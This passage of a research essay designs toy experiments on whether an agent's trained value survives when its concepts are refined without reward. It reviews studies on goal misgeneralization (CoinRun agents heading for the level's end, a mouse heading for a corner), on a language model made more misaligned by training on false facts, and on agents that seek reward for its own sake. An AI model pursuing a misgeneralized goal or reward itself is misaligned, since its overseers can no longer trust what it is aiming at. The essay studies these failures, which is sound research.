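With a language model, the experimenter must choose what the control trains on in place of the new facts. Che and colleagues trained one copy of their model to predict the true next observation, and another to predict a real observation from the wrong moment. On the household tasks, the original model succeeded in 11.5% of single attempts, the copy trained on true observations in 37.3%, and the copy trained on wrong ones in 34.6%. Without the control, the researchers would have attributed about 26 points to a better understanding of the world, but fewer than 3 points depended on the observations being correct. When the researchers stopped supplying a list of permitted actions, the copy trained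 on wrong observations outperformed the copy trained on true ones, 14.5% to 9.0%.

But training a control on false material can change what it knows. The copy with mismatched observations fell from 46% to 27% in prediction accuracy, so it knew less about its world than the original model did. A third copy, trained with random rewards, kept its accuracy and still reached 30.4% on the tasks. Random reward would be a bad choice in the marsh, where reward has to stop, but the experimenter should still check that the control's concepts haven't changed.

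The subject of the control training matters too. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a model trained for compassion towards animals and trained copies of it on 5,000 examples each, with identical settings. The model scored 60% on English questions about animal welfare before this training, 36% after examples of general helpfulness, and 65% after examples of computer programming, which was not a significant change. An experimenter who used the programming examples as the control for biology lessons written as helpful answers might mistake an effect of the helpful style for an effect of the biology. The best control text would resemble the refining text in everything except the distinction that the refining text teaches.

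### Preferences that refinement creates, order, and chance

New knowledge can change an agent's preferences even when the experimenters have not trained a value into it. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained a language model on pairs of datasets that differed in a single fact, true in one and false in the other. The false versions made the model give more misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and the true versions did not. Across the facts, misalignment rose with how strongly the model still believed the truth it had learned to deny (the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another).

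The experimenter also refines some agents that have had no value training. If a sharp sensor draws any agent towards bright feathers, untrained agents will drift towards live birds too, and she shouldn't count the same drift in trained agents as a value surviving. A language model can't provide as clean a control group as the marsh can. The model in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiment had presumably already picked up values from its developers, and part of what the researchers saw may have been those values giving way.

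Another group gets the sharp sensor before its value training. If these agents also guard decoys, the refinement is not to blame, and the reward probably never gave them enough reason to tell decoys from live birds. If they guard only live birds, and the agents that learned with the blurry sensor don't, the order made the difference. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents that learned to reach two objects in succession kept some preference for the features of the earlier one, and when the objects shared a feature, swapping the order could change the final preferences considerably. However, a model of the agents that ignored order predicted their choices almost as well as one that included it, so order explained fairly little of the variation. Both of their stages were value training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when agents learn a concept late.

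Last, the experimenter repeats everything with several random seeds, the numbers that set a network's starting weights and the chance events in its training, because the same recipe can produce very different agents. In Hansen and colleagues' ball-catching task with changed colours, agents trained by a standard method scored 411 on average over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 183. The experimenter would learn very little about the recipe from one marsh agent, even if she tested it for thousands of nights.

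### Calculating the effect of refinement

The estimate is the change in the refined group minus the change in the matched control:

effect of refinement = (R₂ − R₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the refined group's scores before and after refinement, and C₁ and C₂ are the control's scores at the same two times. Suppose the score is the share of trials in which the agent guards a threatened bird instead of going to the charging post. With invented figures, both groups start at 92%. The refined group falls to 71% and the control falls to 85%:

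(71 − 92) − (85 − 92) = −21 − (−7) = −14

Of the 21 points that the refined group lost, 14 are due to refinement. The other 7 would have gone anyway, through forgetting.

This assumes that forgetting affects the refined group as much as the control, which the experimenter can't fully test. A sharper sensor may change the network more than further nights with the blurry one do, and larger changes may overwrite more. The formula then includes the additional forgetting in the effect of refinement. That forgetting is in a sense an effect of refinement, but it would be little evidence about whether the value was attached to the right concept.

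The agents without value training allow a further correction. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they choose the bird in 50% of trials before the sharp sensor and 45% after it, while their own matched control stays at 50%. By simple subtraction, 5 of the 14 points come from a dislike of birds that the sensor produces in any agent, and the other 9 from the weakening of the trained value. This is rough, because a dislike that lowers an agent from 50% to 45% may not lower one at 92% by as much. If the dislike multiplies the odds of choosing the bird by the same factor in both agents, it lowers the trained agent only from 92% to about 90%. The experimenter should decide whether to measure the change in percentage points or in odds before she sees the results.

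The same formula works for the choice between a bird and a decoy, where every blurry-eyed agent starts at about 50%. If the refined group rises to 80% (an invented figure) and the control group stays at about 50%, the effect is +30 points. An agent could therefore lose 14 points on one kind of trial and gain 30 on the other. It would care less about birds than before but direct that care more accurately, and a single combined score would hide this.

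An average can also hide large differences between seeds. Suppose that five seeds give effects of −2, −5, −9, −22 and −32 points. The average is −14, as before, but the usual 95% interval around it runs from about −30 to +2, so the experimenter couldn't rule out an average effect of zero. She might learn more by finding out why the last two agents lost so much.

### Freezing part of the network

She could also prevent some of the forgetting instead of subtracting it. Many agents have one part that turns sensor readings into internal features and another, the action head, that turns those features into choices. If she freezes the action head during refinement, training can't overwrite it. If the value then survives in agents with a frozen head but fades in agents without one, she has evidence that it faded because training overwrote the head, and that the new concepts alone were not enough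 to remove it.

Hansen and colleagues froze the action head in this way when they switched off the reward. One drawback is that the same internal feature can come to stand for something else as the perceiving part goes on learning, and the frozen head will still respond to it as before. The researchers took no explicit steps against this drift, but it did little harm in their tests, even in episodes ten times the usual length. They attributed this to the agents having practised the same puzzle from the start. The drift may do more harm under other kinds of refinement.

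A frozen head may also be unable to use a new distinction. It was trained on blurry features, and if the sharper features for "feathered" and "wooden" come in a form it was not trained to use, the agent will keep guarding decoys even when it can tell them from birds. The experimenter might then conclude that the agent values decoys, when freezing the head has prevented it from changing its behavior.

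The experimenter also has to freeze the right part of the agent, and it isn't always obvious which part that is. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) studies agents that learn several tasks in a row, with replay, and have a world model separate from the "actor" that picks actions. For a task the agents always forgot how to do, the part of the world model that forecasts reward could still tell success from failure about as well as when the task was new, though the researchers had predicted that it would forget selectively. Its scores in three runs were 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times the earlier ones. The forgetting had happened in the actor, so freezing the world model in those agents would have protected what replay already preserved.

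The frozen agents work better as an additional group than as a replacement for the matched control. Developers usually continue training all or much of a system, so a value that survives only when the head is frozen may not survive in practice.

### Whether anyone has run the whole design

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* described the theoretical problem in 2011. A search of the preprint server arXiv in late 2026 found no complete experimental test of it, meaning a study that trains a value on coarse concepts, refines those concepts without a value signal, checks the refinement, and tests the value on the split cases against the controls described here. Someone may have run such an experiment without posting it to arXiv.

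The nearest study is probably *Learning to Undo* by Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang (2026). They trained agents with reward and then changed what the agents could observe, for instance by replacing simple sensor readings with camera images. During adaptation the agents took random sequences of actions without reward, and the algorithm adjusted a map from new observations to old ones until the translated observations had the same statistics as the originals. The old policy then acted on the translated observations. Over five seeds, this gave much better results than learning from scratch with the same amount of experience in the changed world.

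Like de Blanc's φ, the map runs from the new ontology to the old one, so a marsh agent that used it would keep guarding decoys. This is a strength for Mahajan and colleagues, who wanted to recover an old skill. They measured success by the original reward, which never depended on the new distinctions.

Research on agents that meet sudden changes is related, but *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) changes the agent's environment while keeping its goal and the form of its observations constant. Each of the studies below supplies part of the experiment.

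| Study | Parts of the design it runs | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahajan and colleagues | No reward while the senses change; five seeds | New distinctions the agent can use; a matched control |
| Hansen and colleagues | No reward while perception adapts; frozen action head; ten seeds | A concept split; a matched control |
| Brown and Young | Choices between new pairs of objects; different orders of training | A refinement; a second stage without reward; more than one seed per agent |
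| Seawell and colleagues | A value installed beforehand; further training with matched settings | An intended refinement; a group without value training |
| Che and colleagues | A matched control; a check on what the model learned | A trained value |

The design would not take much compute in a toy world. Each seed requires five agents: the refined one, its matched control, one that gets the sharp sensor first, one refined without value training, and a matched control for that one. Ten seeds would require fifty agents, about a sixth of the 298 that Brown and Young trained for their mazes.

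## Enlarging the world in which the agent acts

An experimenter can refine an agent's concepts without changing its sensors by moving it to a larger world that contains things it has never encountered. For example, she could keep the blurry sensor and open a gate into the next marsh. The agent would then have more water to patrol, and some of the smudges it sees there may behave unlike any at home. Whether its value extends to the new water depends partly on how it has grouped the places and objects it already knows.

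### Old classes and new states

A state abstraction is a rule that groups detailed situations, or states, into coarser classes. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) writes it as a function φ that assigns a class φ(s) to every state s. The agent chooses its action based only on the class, so it treats all states in a class alike.

In Abel's example, an agent has to walk down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. The hallway is a grid N cells wide and M cells long, and only the agent's row matters for reaching the exit. If φ ignores the column, the N×M states shrink to M classes, and the agent has to learn only once per row that it should walk forward.

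Suppose builders then widen the hallway. Every new cell lies in a row the agent knows, so it belongs to an old class, and the agent walks forward from it as it does from the other cells in that row. This isn't a refinement, because the agent has no new distinctions to draw. If the builders lengthen the hallway instead, the new rows belong to no old class. An agent that looks up its actions in a table will find no entry for those rows. A neural network computes some action for any input, so it extrapolates from the rows it trained on.

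*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. A hallway agent that drifted like this would probably keep walking forward, since forward was nearly always right. The marsh agent would do much worse, because it can't guard a bird without responding to where the bird is. But networks don't always lose their preferences in unfamiliar conditions. Brown and Young's agents chose consistently even between objects whose colours and shapes they had never seen in training, though the mazes stayed the same size.

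### When an old class gives the wrong answer

A value carries over to any new state that falls into an old class, but it may be the wrong value for that state. In Abel's definition, the reward for a coarse class is a weighted average of the rewards for the states inside it. Suppose that reaching a live bird is worth 1, reaching a decoy is worth 0, and eight in ten smudges at home are birds:

reward for a smudge = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

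If reaching a battery-charging post is worth 0.6 and smudges are worth 0.8 on average, the agent should prefer a smudge to the post. In the next marsh, where hunters are busier and half the smudges are decoys, the average is 0.5 and the agent should prefer the post. An agent that still rates smudges at 0.8 will wrongly choose the smudge. Its value has extended perfectly to the new marsh, but its average is out of date.

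Abel reviews five kinds of state abstraction, ranked by how much the states in a class must have in common. The strictest lets two states share a class only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each class with the same probability. The loosest requires only that the best policy take the same action in both. All but the loosest guarantee that the agent loses nothing by ignoring the differences within a class. The hallway meets the strictest standard because cells in the same row meet both of its conditions.

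This guarantee applies to only one world. If the new part of the hallway has a pit in its left-hand column, the agent needs to know its column again. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general rule that if an abstraction groups two states that an optimal policy would distinguish, the best policy available under that abstraction gets worse. So a grouping that was harmless during value training can lower performance when the world grows.

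### Why an agent with fewer classes can go further

An extra distinction may matter later, but Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that too many distinctions can stop an agent from coping with a larger world. Their main example is the children's game of "hot and cold", in which an agent on an endless grid looks for a goal without knowing its own position. After each move it learns only whether it has got warmer or colder.

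The researchers gave the agent a memory of its last few moves and readings, and treated each possible memory as a class. For starting points within three steps of the goal, they worked out the best action for each memory and stored the answers in a table. They then started the agent 10, 50 and 100 steps from the goal and counted its mistakes. When its memory wasn't in the table, the agent moved at random.

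At 50 steps from the goal, agents with a four-step memory did best. Agents that remembered only one or two steps made many more mistakes, because such short memories give too little information about the direction of the goal. Agents that remembered more than four steps also did worse. A long memory comes close to recording an exact position, and far from the goal these agents built up memories that had never occurred during training. When they did find their memory in the table, they made few mistakes. With a four-step memory, the number of mistakes grew with the distance to the goal, but the ratio of mistakes to distance did not.

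In a second example, an agent in a corridor sees a sign pointing left or right when it starts, and nothing afterwards. If it uses its whole history, it soon does no better than random movement as the distance grows, because it never encountered such long histories in training. If it remembers only the sign, it can learn the task from nearby starting points and solve it from any distance. This abstraction can't make up for gaps in training, though, so an agent that had seen only one of the two signs would not know what to do with the other.

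Mustakim and Lehnert also prove a bound on how much performance an agent can lose when it moves to a different task. Some of the loss comes from grouping states that differ, and this part shrinks as the number of classes grows. Another part comes from meeting classes that the agent never visited in training. If the agent trains for T steps and has n classes, the expected share it has never visited is

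(n − 1) / (T + n − 1),

assuming that every possible pattern of visits is equally likely. After 1,000 steps, an agent with 8 classes would have missed less than 1% of them, and an agent with 1,000 classes would have missed half. The total loss is therefore U-shaped, with the best number of classes somewhere in the middle.

Real training doesn't visit classes so evenly, and a neural network would extrapolate from an unfamiliar memory instead of moving at random. The result still matters for a retention test because a refinement adds classes, so a refined agent may do worse in a larger world even if it wants the same things as before. An agent with few classes may cope well in the larger world but keep making its old mistakes there, as the marsh agent would if it guarded every smudge in the next marsh.

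### The Flatland experiment

Ongchoco and colleagues compared an enlargement that fits an agent's old classes with one that does not. The philosopher L. A. Paul, one of the four researchers, calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it. A colourblind person can't work out what red looks like without seeing it, for example, but someone who has tasted avocados, raspberries and milkshakes can roughly imagine an avocado and raspberry milkshake. The team proposed counting a change as transformative if an agent's earlier knowledge saves it no time in learning to act in its new situation.

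The experiment's setting comes from *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's novel about a two-dimensional world. An agent moves around a 10×10 grid that contains one of four rectangles, and must identify which one it is. It observes only its own position and direction, and whether the object blocks each of five lines of sight. Every move or turn has a reward of −0.10. The agent can name the object once, which ends the episode with a reward of 2,000 if the answer is right or −1,000 if it is wrong.

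A standard planning program calculated the agent's policy from a full description of this world, and the researchers used the program's computing time to measure how much the agent had to learn. To check this measure, they damaged finished policies and timed how long the program took to repair them, with 1,000 runs at each level of damage. Repairs took 30.07 seconds on average when 25% of the policy was intact, 26.60 seconds at 50%, and 18.48 seconds at 75%.

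They then either enlarged the flat grid to 12×12 or kept its size and added a third dimension, so that the agent could jump above the grid and get new readings of the object by looking down. In both conditions, they compared an agent that started with its old policy to a copy that started with a scrambled version of it, in which they had randomly shuffled which action went with which situation. The scrambled policy stored as much information as the old one, but none of it was useful.

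| New world | Time with the old policy | Time with the scrambled policy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger flat grid | 8.35 seconds | 73.05 seconds |
| Third dimension | 6.70 seconds | 6.78 seconds |

The old policy made learning almost nine times faster in the larger flat world. In the three-dimensional world it made no reliable difference. Both agents learned quickly there because they could jump up and look down at the object instead of walking around it. This leaves some doubt about why the old policy didn't help, since there was much less learning time to save.

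The researchers also measured how much the agent's choice of actions changed, weighted by how often it visited each place. The change averaged 0.024 with the third dimension and 0.004 in the larger flat grid. With the third dimension, the agent mostly changed its actions near the edges of the grid, where it spent most of its time, while in the larger flat grid it mostly changed them near the centre. In a separate survey, people judged that the three-dimensional world would be harder to imagine, would change their behaviour more, and would be harder to describe to other flat creatures.

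### Why saved time is not a kept value

Ongchoco and colleagues use "knowledge" to mean the policy, the agent's way of getting what it wants. The reward in each world defines what it wants. The planning program can't calculate a policy without a reward, so the researchers supplied the same 2,000 points for a correct answer in the larger grid and when they added the third dimension. No agent in this experiment could therefore lose its value. The agent that gained a third dimension still wanted to name the object, but had to find a new way to do so.

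An agent could also reuse nearly all of its policy while its value changed completely. Suppose the experimenter moved the agent to the 12×12 grid and rewarded it with 2,000 points for a wrong answer. It would still need to know which rectangle it was looking at, if only to avoid naming it. It would presumably walk around the object much as before, learn quickly, and then give a wrong answer. The short computing time would correctly suggest that its knowledge had survived, even though its value had reversed.

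Ongchoco and colleagues suggest their framework may help distinguish kinds of value change, but they did not test this. To test it, an experimenter would have to stop the reward before the world changes and look at what the agent chooses.

### A retention test on a small grid

The marsh can be turned into such a test. The old world is a 10×10 grid of still water containing birds, decoys and charging posts. Birds and decoys don't move in still water, and both appear as identical smudges through the blurry sensor. During value training, the agent earns 1 for reaching a bird, 0.6 for reaching a post and nothing for reaching a decoy, and each step costs 0.01. As in Brown and Young's mazes, an episode ends when the agent reaches an object or after 200 steps. Since eight in ten smudges are birds, the agent should learn to prefer a smudge to a post.

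The experimenter has to scatter the objects widely, or the agent may learn to value a place instead of the objects. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study this mistake with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. They prove that a few exceptions may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. For example, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops within 0.01 of the best possible score, the mouse may still head for the corner even though the cheese was elsewhere in 1% of mazes.

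The experimenter adds a ring of 44 cells around the grid, making it 12×12. Water flows in the ring, so decoys drift with the current, while birds paddle against it and stay in place. The sensor is as blurry as before, but the agent can now tell a bird from a decoy by watching a smudge in the ring for a few steps. The old category of smudges therefore splits into two, and the agent should prefer birds, because value training rewarded birds and not decoys.

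The agent explores the larger grid and learns only to predict its next sensor reading. The experimenter switches off the rewards for birds and posts and the penalty for each step. If she left the step penalty on, the agent would learn to end each episode quickly by running to the nearest object, whatever it was.

The world model may need extra capacity to represent the new distinction. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) describes a method that adds variables to a world model by widening its input and output layers, then trains mainly the new parts on a small number of samples. This would leave most of the old model intact, but the new variable also has to affect what the agent does. If its connections to the action head start at zero and no reward adjusts them, the agent will ignore it, and the agent's choices will not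 be evidence about its values. A safer option is an agent whose action head already reads from a memory of recent observations, so that the difference between drifting and staying in place can develop inside that memory.

The matched control explores the same 44 cells for the same number of steps, but with still water in the ring, so it learns about a larger world without learning to tell birds from decoys. A second control is a copy of the agent with a scrambled policy, as in the Flatland experiment, and it shows what happens by luck. A decoy that drifts around the ring may bump into a wandering agent more often than a bird that stays put, and the experimenter could mistake this for a preference.

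All the groups take the same tests, with the current running and no reward or further learning. The experimenter places the objects at equal distances from the agent and lets decoys drift towards it in half the episodes and away from it in the other half. The experimenter then counts how often the agent reaches each object first and how often it reaches neither.

| Trial | Where | What she learns |
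|---|---|---|
| Post alone | Ring | Whether the agent can find its way in the new cells |
| Smudge or post | Old grid | Whether it still prefers smudges where nothing has changed |
| Bird or post | Ring | Whether it still prefers birds in the new cells |
| Decoy or post | Ring | Whether it still goes to decoys once it can recognise them |
| Bird or decoy | Old grid | Whether some unintended clue gives decoys away in still water |
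| Frog or post | Old grid | What it does with an object outside all its old classes |

The trials with a post are the most informative. An agent that values birds should choose the bird over the post and the post over the decoy. An agent that values smudges should choose both the bird and the decoy over the post, and so should the matched control, because it can't tell the bird from the decoy. If an agent chooses the post both times in the ring but still goes to smudges in the old grid, its value has not extended to the new cells. The frog gives a sensor reading that the agent never received in training, so the experimenter should record the agent's choice but not count either option as a loss.

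She needs the trial with the post alone because an agent with the right value can still fail in a larger world. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) reports that a network trained on 39×39 mazes solved mazes of that size almost perfectly, whatever the length of the route, but did less well on 99×99 mazes. If the marsh agent reaches neither birds nor posts in the ring, it has probably got lost. If it reaches posts but ignores birds, its value is more likely to be the problem.

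A hundred episodes for each pair of objects, as in Brown and Young's mazes, are enough here to detect large effects in a single agent. An agent that chooses the bird 80% of the time in the long run will usually choose it in 72 to 88 of 100 episodes.

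## Giving the agent finer features

The experimenter can also leave the marsh as it is and improve the agent's senses. Suppose she fits a heat camera next to the blurry sensor but blanks its reading throughout value training. Live birds are warm and decoys are cold, so when she switches the camera on, smudges that used to look alike give different readings. She can choose which distinction the agent gains and when.

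### Switching on a hidden input

To hide the heat reading, she replaces it with zero. This leaves a trap inside the network. Take one unit in the network's first layer, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

h = w₁ × darkness + w₂ × heat

Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input. While heat is always zero, w₂ keeps its random starting value. If that value is 0.3, every warm bird will add 0.3 to the unit as soon as the camera comes on. The agent's choices could then shift for reasons unrelated to its values or to anything it has learned about heat.

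Engineers who add sensors to trained robots avoid this by setting the new weights to zero at the switch. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a humanoid robot's controller that grew this way from 253 inputs to 274 and still reproduced its old actions to within 0.00001. The new weights can learn from the first update because their inputs now vary. *Progressive Reinforcement Learning with Distillation for Multi-Skilled Motion Control* (2018) used a similar method to split a concept. A simulated character had trouble telling flat ground from a slope using only the state of its own body, so the researchers gave its controller readings of the terrain. Both projects aimed to improve performance and kept training with reward, which the marsh experimenter can't do.

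### Learning what heat means without reward

With the camera on and the reward off, the agent explores the marsh and learns to predict its next observation. It will learn to use the heat reading only if heat helps it predict something. So the experimenter gives the agent a microphone from the start of value training and has live birds call when the agent reaches them, while decoys stay silent. Heat now predicts the call, so errors in predicting the call push w₂ away from zero.

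The call also links the new distinction to the old value. The agent had no heat reading during value training, so it could not have connected warmth with reward, but it earned a reward only when it heard a call. Suppose the agent plans ahead using a component that predicts reward, and the experimenter freezes this component when value training ends. After the refinement, the agent can predict that a warm smudge will call, and the frozen component will predict a reward for the call. The agent should then choose warm smudges, though it was never rewarded for warmth. An agent that acts purely from habit doesn't use its predictions to choose, so it might predict every call correctly and still visit every smudge.

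The experimenter can vary how closely value training ties reward to the call. If one smudge in five is a silent decoy that earns nothing, the agent has some reason to value the call or whatever it stands for. If there are no decoys, every smudge calls, and the reward fits smudges and calls equally well. Either choice is then defensible, as it was for the diamond-maker with carbon-13. She could train agents with different shares of decoys to find out how much evidence an agent needs before its value follows the finer concept.

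She should not speed up this stage by reusing the agent's old model of the world the way *Transfer RL across Observation Feature Spaces via Model-Based Regularization* does. The marsh agent's old model contains only smudges, so training a network to agree with it would do little to teach the network to distinguish birds from decoys.

### Choosing between objects that used to look alike

The experimenter switches off learning and has the agent choose between a warm smudge and a cold one, then between each smudge and a charging post. Two further trials check that the camera is responsible for any preference. In one, she blanks the camera again. An agent that picked birds by their heat should go back to choosing at random, and if it still picks birds, it is using some other clue. In the other, she swaps the two readings, so that the decoy appears warm and the bird cold. The agent should now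 head for the decoy, but this mistake would not count against its value, because she gave it false information.

The agent might also have come to value warmth itself. To find out, she can put heaters in some of the decoys, let the agent learn without reward that the heated decoys stay silent, and then offer them again. An agent that values the call should lose interest in them, while one that values warmth should keep visiting them.

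The matched control also gets a camera and the same further training, but each of its readings comes from an object chosen at random, so the readings carry no information about which smudges are birds. The experimenter should also run half the agents in a marsh where the birds are cold and the decoys warm, since a network may respond to strong readings whatever they mean.

### The coin at the end of the level

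In the best-known experiment on features that coincide in training but not afterwards, game agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to random places.

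These agents could see the coin all along, so their senses did not improve. But the experiment shows why the marsh experimenter must keep the camera blank throughout value training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere. A few exceptions are not always enough, as the mouse that looked for cheese in the corner showed. Still, if the camera came on for a few nights, the agent might learn from the reward itself to prefer warm smudges.

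Langosco and colleagues also tested which of two features agents had learned to value. They trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agents went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the line blocked the way to it. They followed colour rather than shape, though the reward fitted both equally well.

In a later study, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) had a trained *CoinRun* agent keep learning after the coin moved, without any reward from the game. The agent explored 50 of the new levels and recorded what it saw in its first 50 steps. The researchers' algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two guesses at the true reward, which corresponded to reaching the end of the level and getting the coin. A person could then pick the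 right guess by looking at one typical image for each. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen guess.

| Agent | Share of levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.5% |
| Standard training only | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both guesses | 65.4% |
| Pursues the guess a person picked | 71.7% |

The person's choice is a tiny value signal, so only the 65.4% score bears on refinement without reward. That score is well above the standard agent's, but the standard agent had no further training in the new levels, so some of the gain may come from practice. The algorithm belongs to Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked, which makes the result hard for others to check. Still, the study suggests that an agent can learn from unrewarded experience that its training was consistent with two goals. A marsh agent that did this could ask its trainers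 about decoys instead of guessing.

### What Brown and Young's agents went on wanting

Brown and Young studied more systematically how values attach to features and what happens to those values when training continues. Each maze was an 8×8 grid, which the agent saw as a colour picture. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. The goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), making twelve objects.

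Brown and Young trained one agent on each of twelve objects for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training. The other 190 agents in the study trained with a distractor, a second object that earned nothing. For the tests, Brown and Young added a colour (green) and two shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond) that had never earned any agent a reward. This made 24 possible objects, and they tested every agent on all 276 pairs.

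The scores that predicted which object an agent would favour come from the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. Under this system, each object has a single score, and the chance that the agent picks one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the rest, excluding near-ties. The agents' training did not require this consistency, since each agent had learned only to reach one object at a time.

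An agent trained to reach a red cross later preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red things and cared only weakly about diamonds. In general, the agents valued shape more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. The two teams used different shapes and colours, so an experimenter can't assume that agents will always value one kind of feature more.

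Values learned early in training also lasted. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more kinds of object in the tests.

When two successive goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and kept the second goal's other feature from gaining much. Agents that learned to reach a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than agents trained only on red crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that already expects food when it hears a tone learns little about a light that later comes on with the tone. The same could happen to the marsh agent if its trainers kept rewarding it in a marsh without decoys while the heat camera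 was on. Its old value for smudges would already lead it to the full reward, so training would give little value to warmth.

Blocking also explains why the order of training mattered when the two goals shared a feature. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

### Simulating how a value forms

Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call latent policy gradients. It predicts an agent's preferences from a list of the goals it trained on, without looking at the agent. It works as follows:

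1. Describe each object by ten features, four colours and six shapes, each either present (1) or absent (0).
2. Give a simulated agent ten adjustable numbers, w. A matrix S converts them into a value for each feature, and the object's total value, v, is the sum of its features' values.
3. Turn value into behaviour. The chance p that the agent pursues an object instead of ignoring it is eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ), so an object with a value of 0 has a 50% chance.
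4. Simulate the first stage of training by changing w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases p + τ·h(p) for the goal object. The entropy h(p) is greatest when p is 50%, so a larger τ (tau) keeps the agent's behaviour more random.
5. Simulate the second stage in the same way with the new goal, starting from the w that the first stage left behind.
6. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the mismatch. This takes 57 numbers in all, and every agent shares them.

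The simulated training stops when the slope of p + τ·h(p) with respect to p reaches zero. That slope is 1 + τ·ln((1 − p)/p), which equals 1 − τv because ln((1 − p)/p) = −v. Training therefore stops at v = 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the value of a goal settles at about 1.43 and the chance of pursuing it at about 81%.

A simplified version is enough to produce the main findings. In it, all features start at zero, learn equally fast and do not affect one another. If the agent trains on a red diamond, the total value has to rise from 0 to 1.43, and red and diamond share the rise equally, gaining 0.72 each. The agent then trains on a red cross. Red already contributes 0.72, so only 0.72 is missing, and red and cross each gain 0.36.

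| Feature | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross, then red diamond | Red cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| Diamond | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Cross | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The diamond keeps its value through the second stage because nothing in that stage lowers it. Red gains from both stages, and the cross gets half the value it would have got from the second stage alone. Reversing the stages swaps the values of the diamond and the cross. If the second goal were a blue cross, it would share no feature with the first, and the order would make no difference.

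In the full model, the agent also learns the value of some features faster than others. With the fitted parameters, and ignoring the starting value, an agent trained on a red cross assigns about two thirds of the goal's value to the shape and one third to the colour. If it is trained on a red diamond, it assigns slightly more than half to the colour.

Brown and Young measured the mismatch between predicted and actual choices by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used to compare ontologies. Treating all outcomes as equally likely gave 0.368, and their model gave 0.151. Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices gave 0.092, the best that any model with one score per object could do. A version of their model that used only the last goal did much worse, at 0.204. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the two-stage agents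 far better than guessing (0.185 against 0.378).

The experiment does not test refinement alone, since its second stage rewards a new goal and the agents could see every colour and shape from the start. But because only reward changes w, the model predicts that refinement without reward would leave the agent's values exactly as they were. If the values did change, the cause would be something outside the model, such as a change in how the network represents the features.

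The mazes would be easy to adapt. The experimenter could draw every object in grey during value training, add the colours afterwards, and let the agents learn to predict what they see. She could then test all the pairs as Brown and Young did.

### A potion that makes the agent worse at what it values

An agent can also gain a finer concept by learning what things do. Peli Grietzer has proposed an experiment on this, starting from a human example. Someone who studies mathematics every evening takes ketamine before one session. The evening is enjoyable, which reinforces taking ketamine. But the person also learns that ketamine ruins the studying, and if they already care enough about mathematics, this knowledge will stop them from taking it again. Reinforcement works gradually, while a single experience can teach what the drug does, so the person's care for mathematics may stop them before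 a habit becomes strong. Grietzer's reasoning draws on shard theory, which holds that reward builds up many separate values in an agent, each active in certain situations.

In his proposed game, the agent earns reward for jumping high. After some training, the experimenter adds items that raise or lower how high the agent can jump, and trains it a little more. She then introduces green potions, which lower the agent's jumps but multiply its reward enough to leave it better off. For example, using invented figures, an agent that jumps 100 centimetres and earns one point per centimetre gets 100 points. A green potion cuts the jump to 80 centimetres but doubles the points per centimetre, so the agent gets 160.

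Grietzer tentatively guesses that the agent will try green potions and then avoid them, because it already strongly tends to avoid whatever makes it jump lower. He says the outcome may depend on which of two kinds of learning is faster, since each potion also reinforces drinking potions. He also suggests red potions, which make the agent jump higher but reduce its overall reward. He expects repeated use to train the agent out of drinking them, and wonders whether this would also lead it to form some concept of reward. If so, an agent that met red potions first might respond to green ones more like an agent that seeks reward for its own sake.

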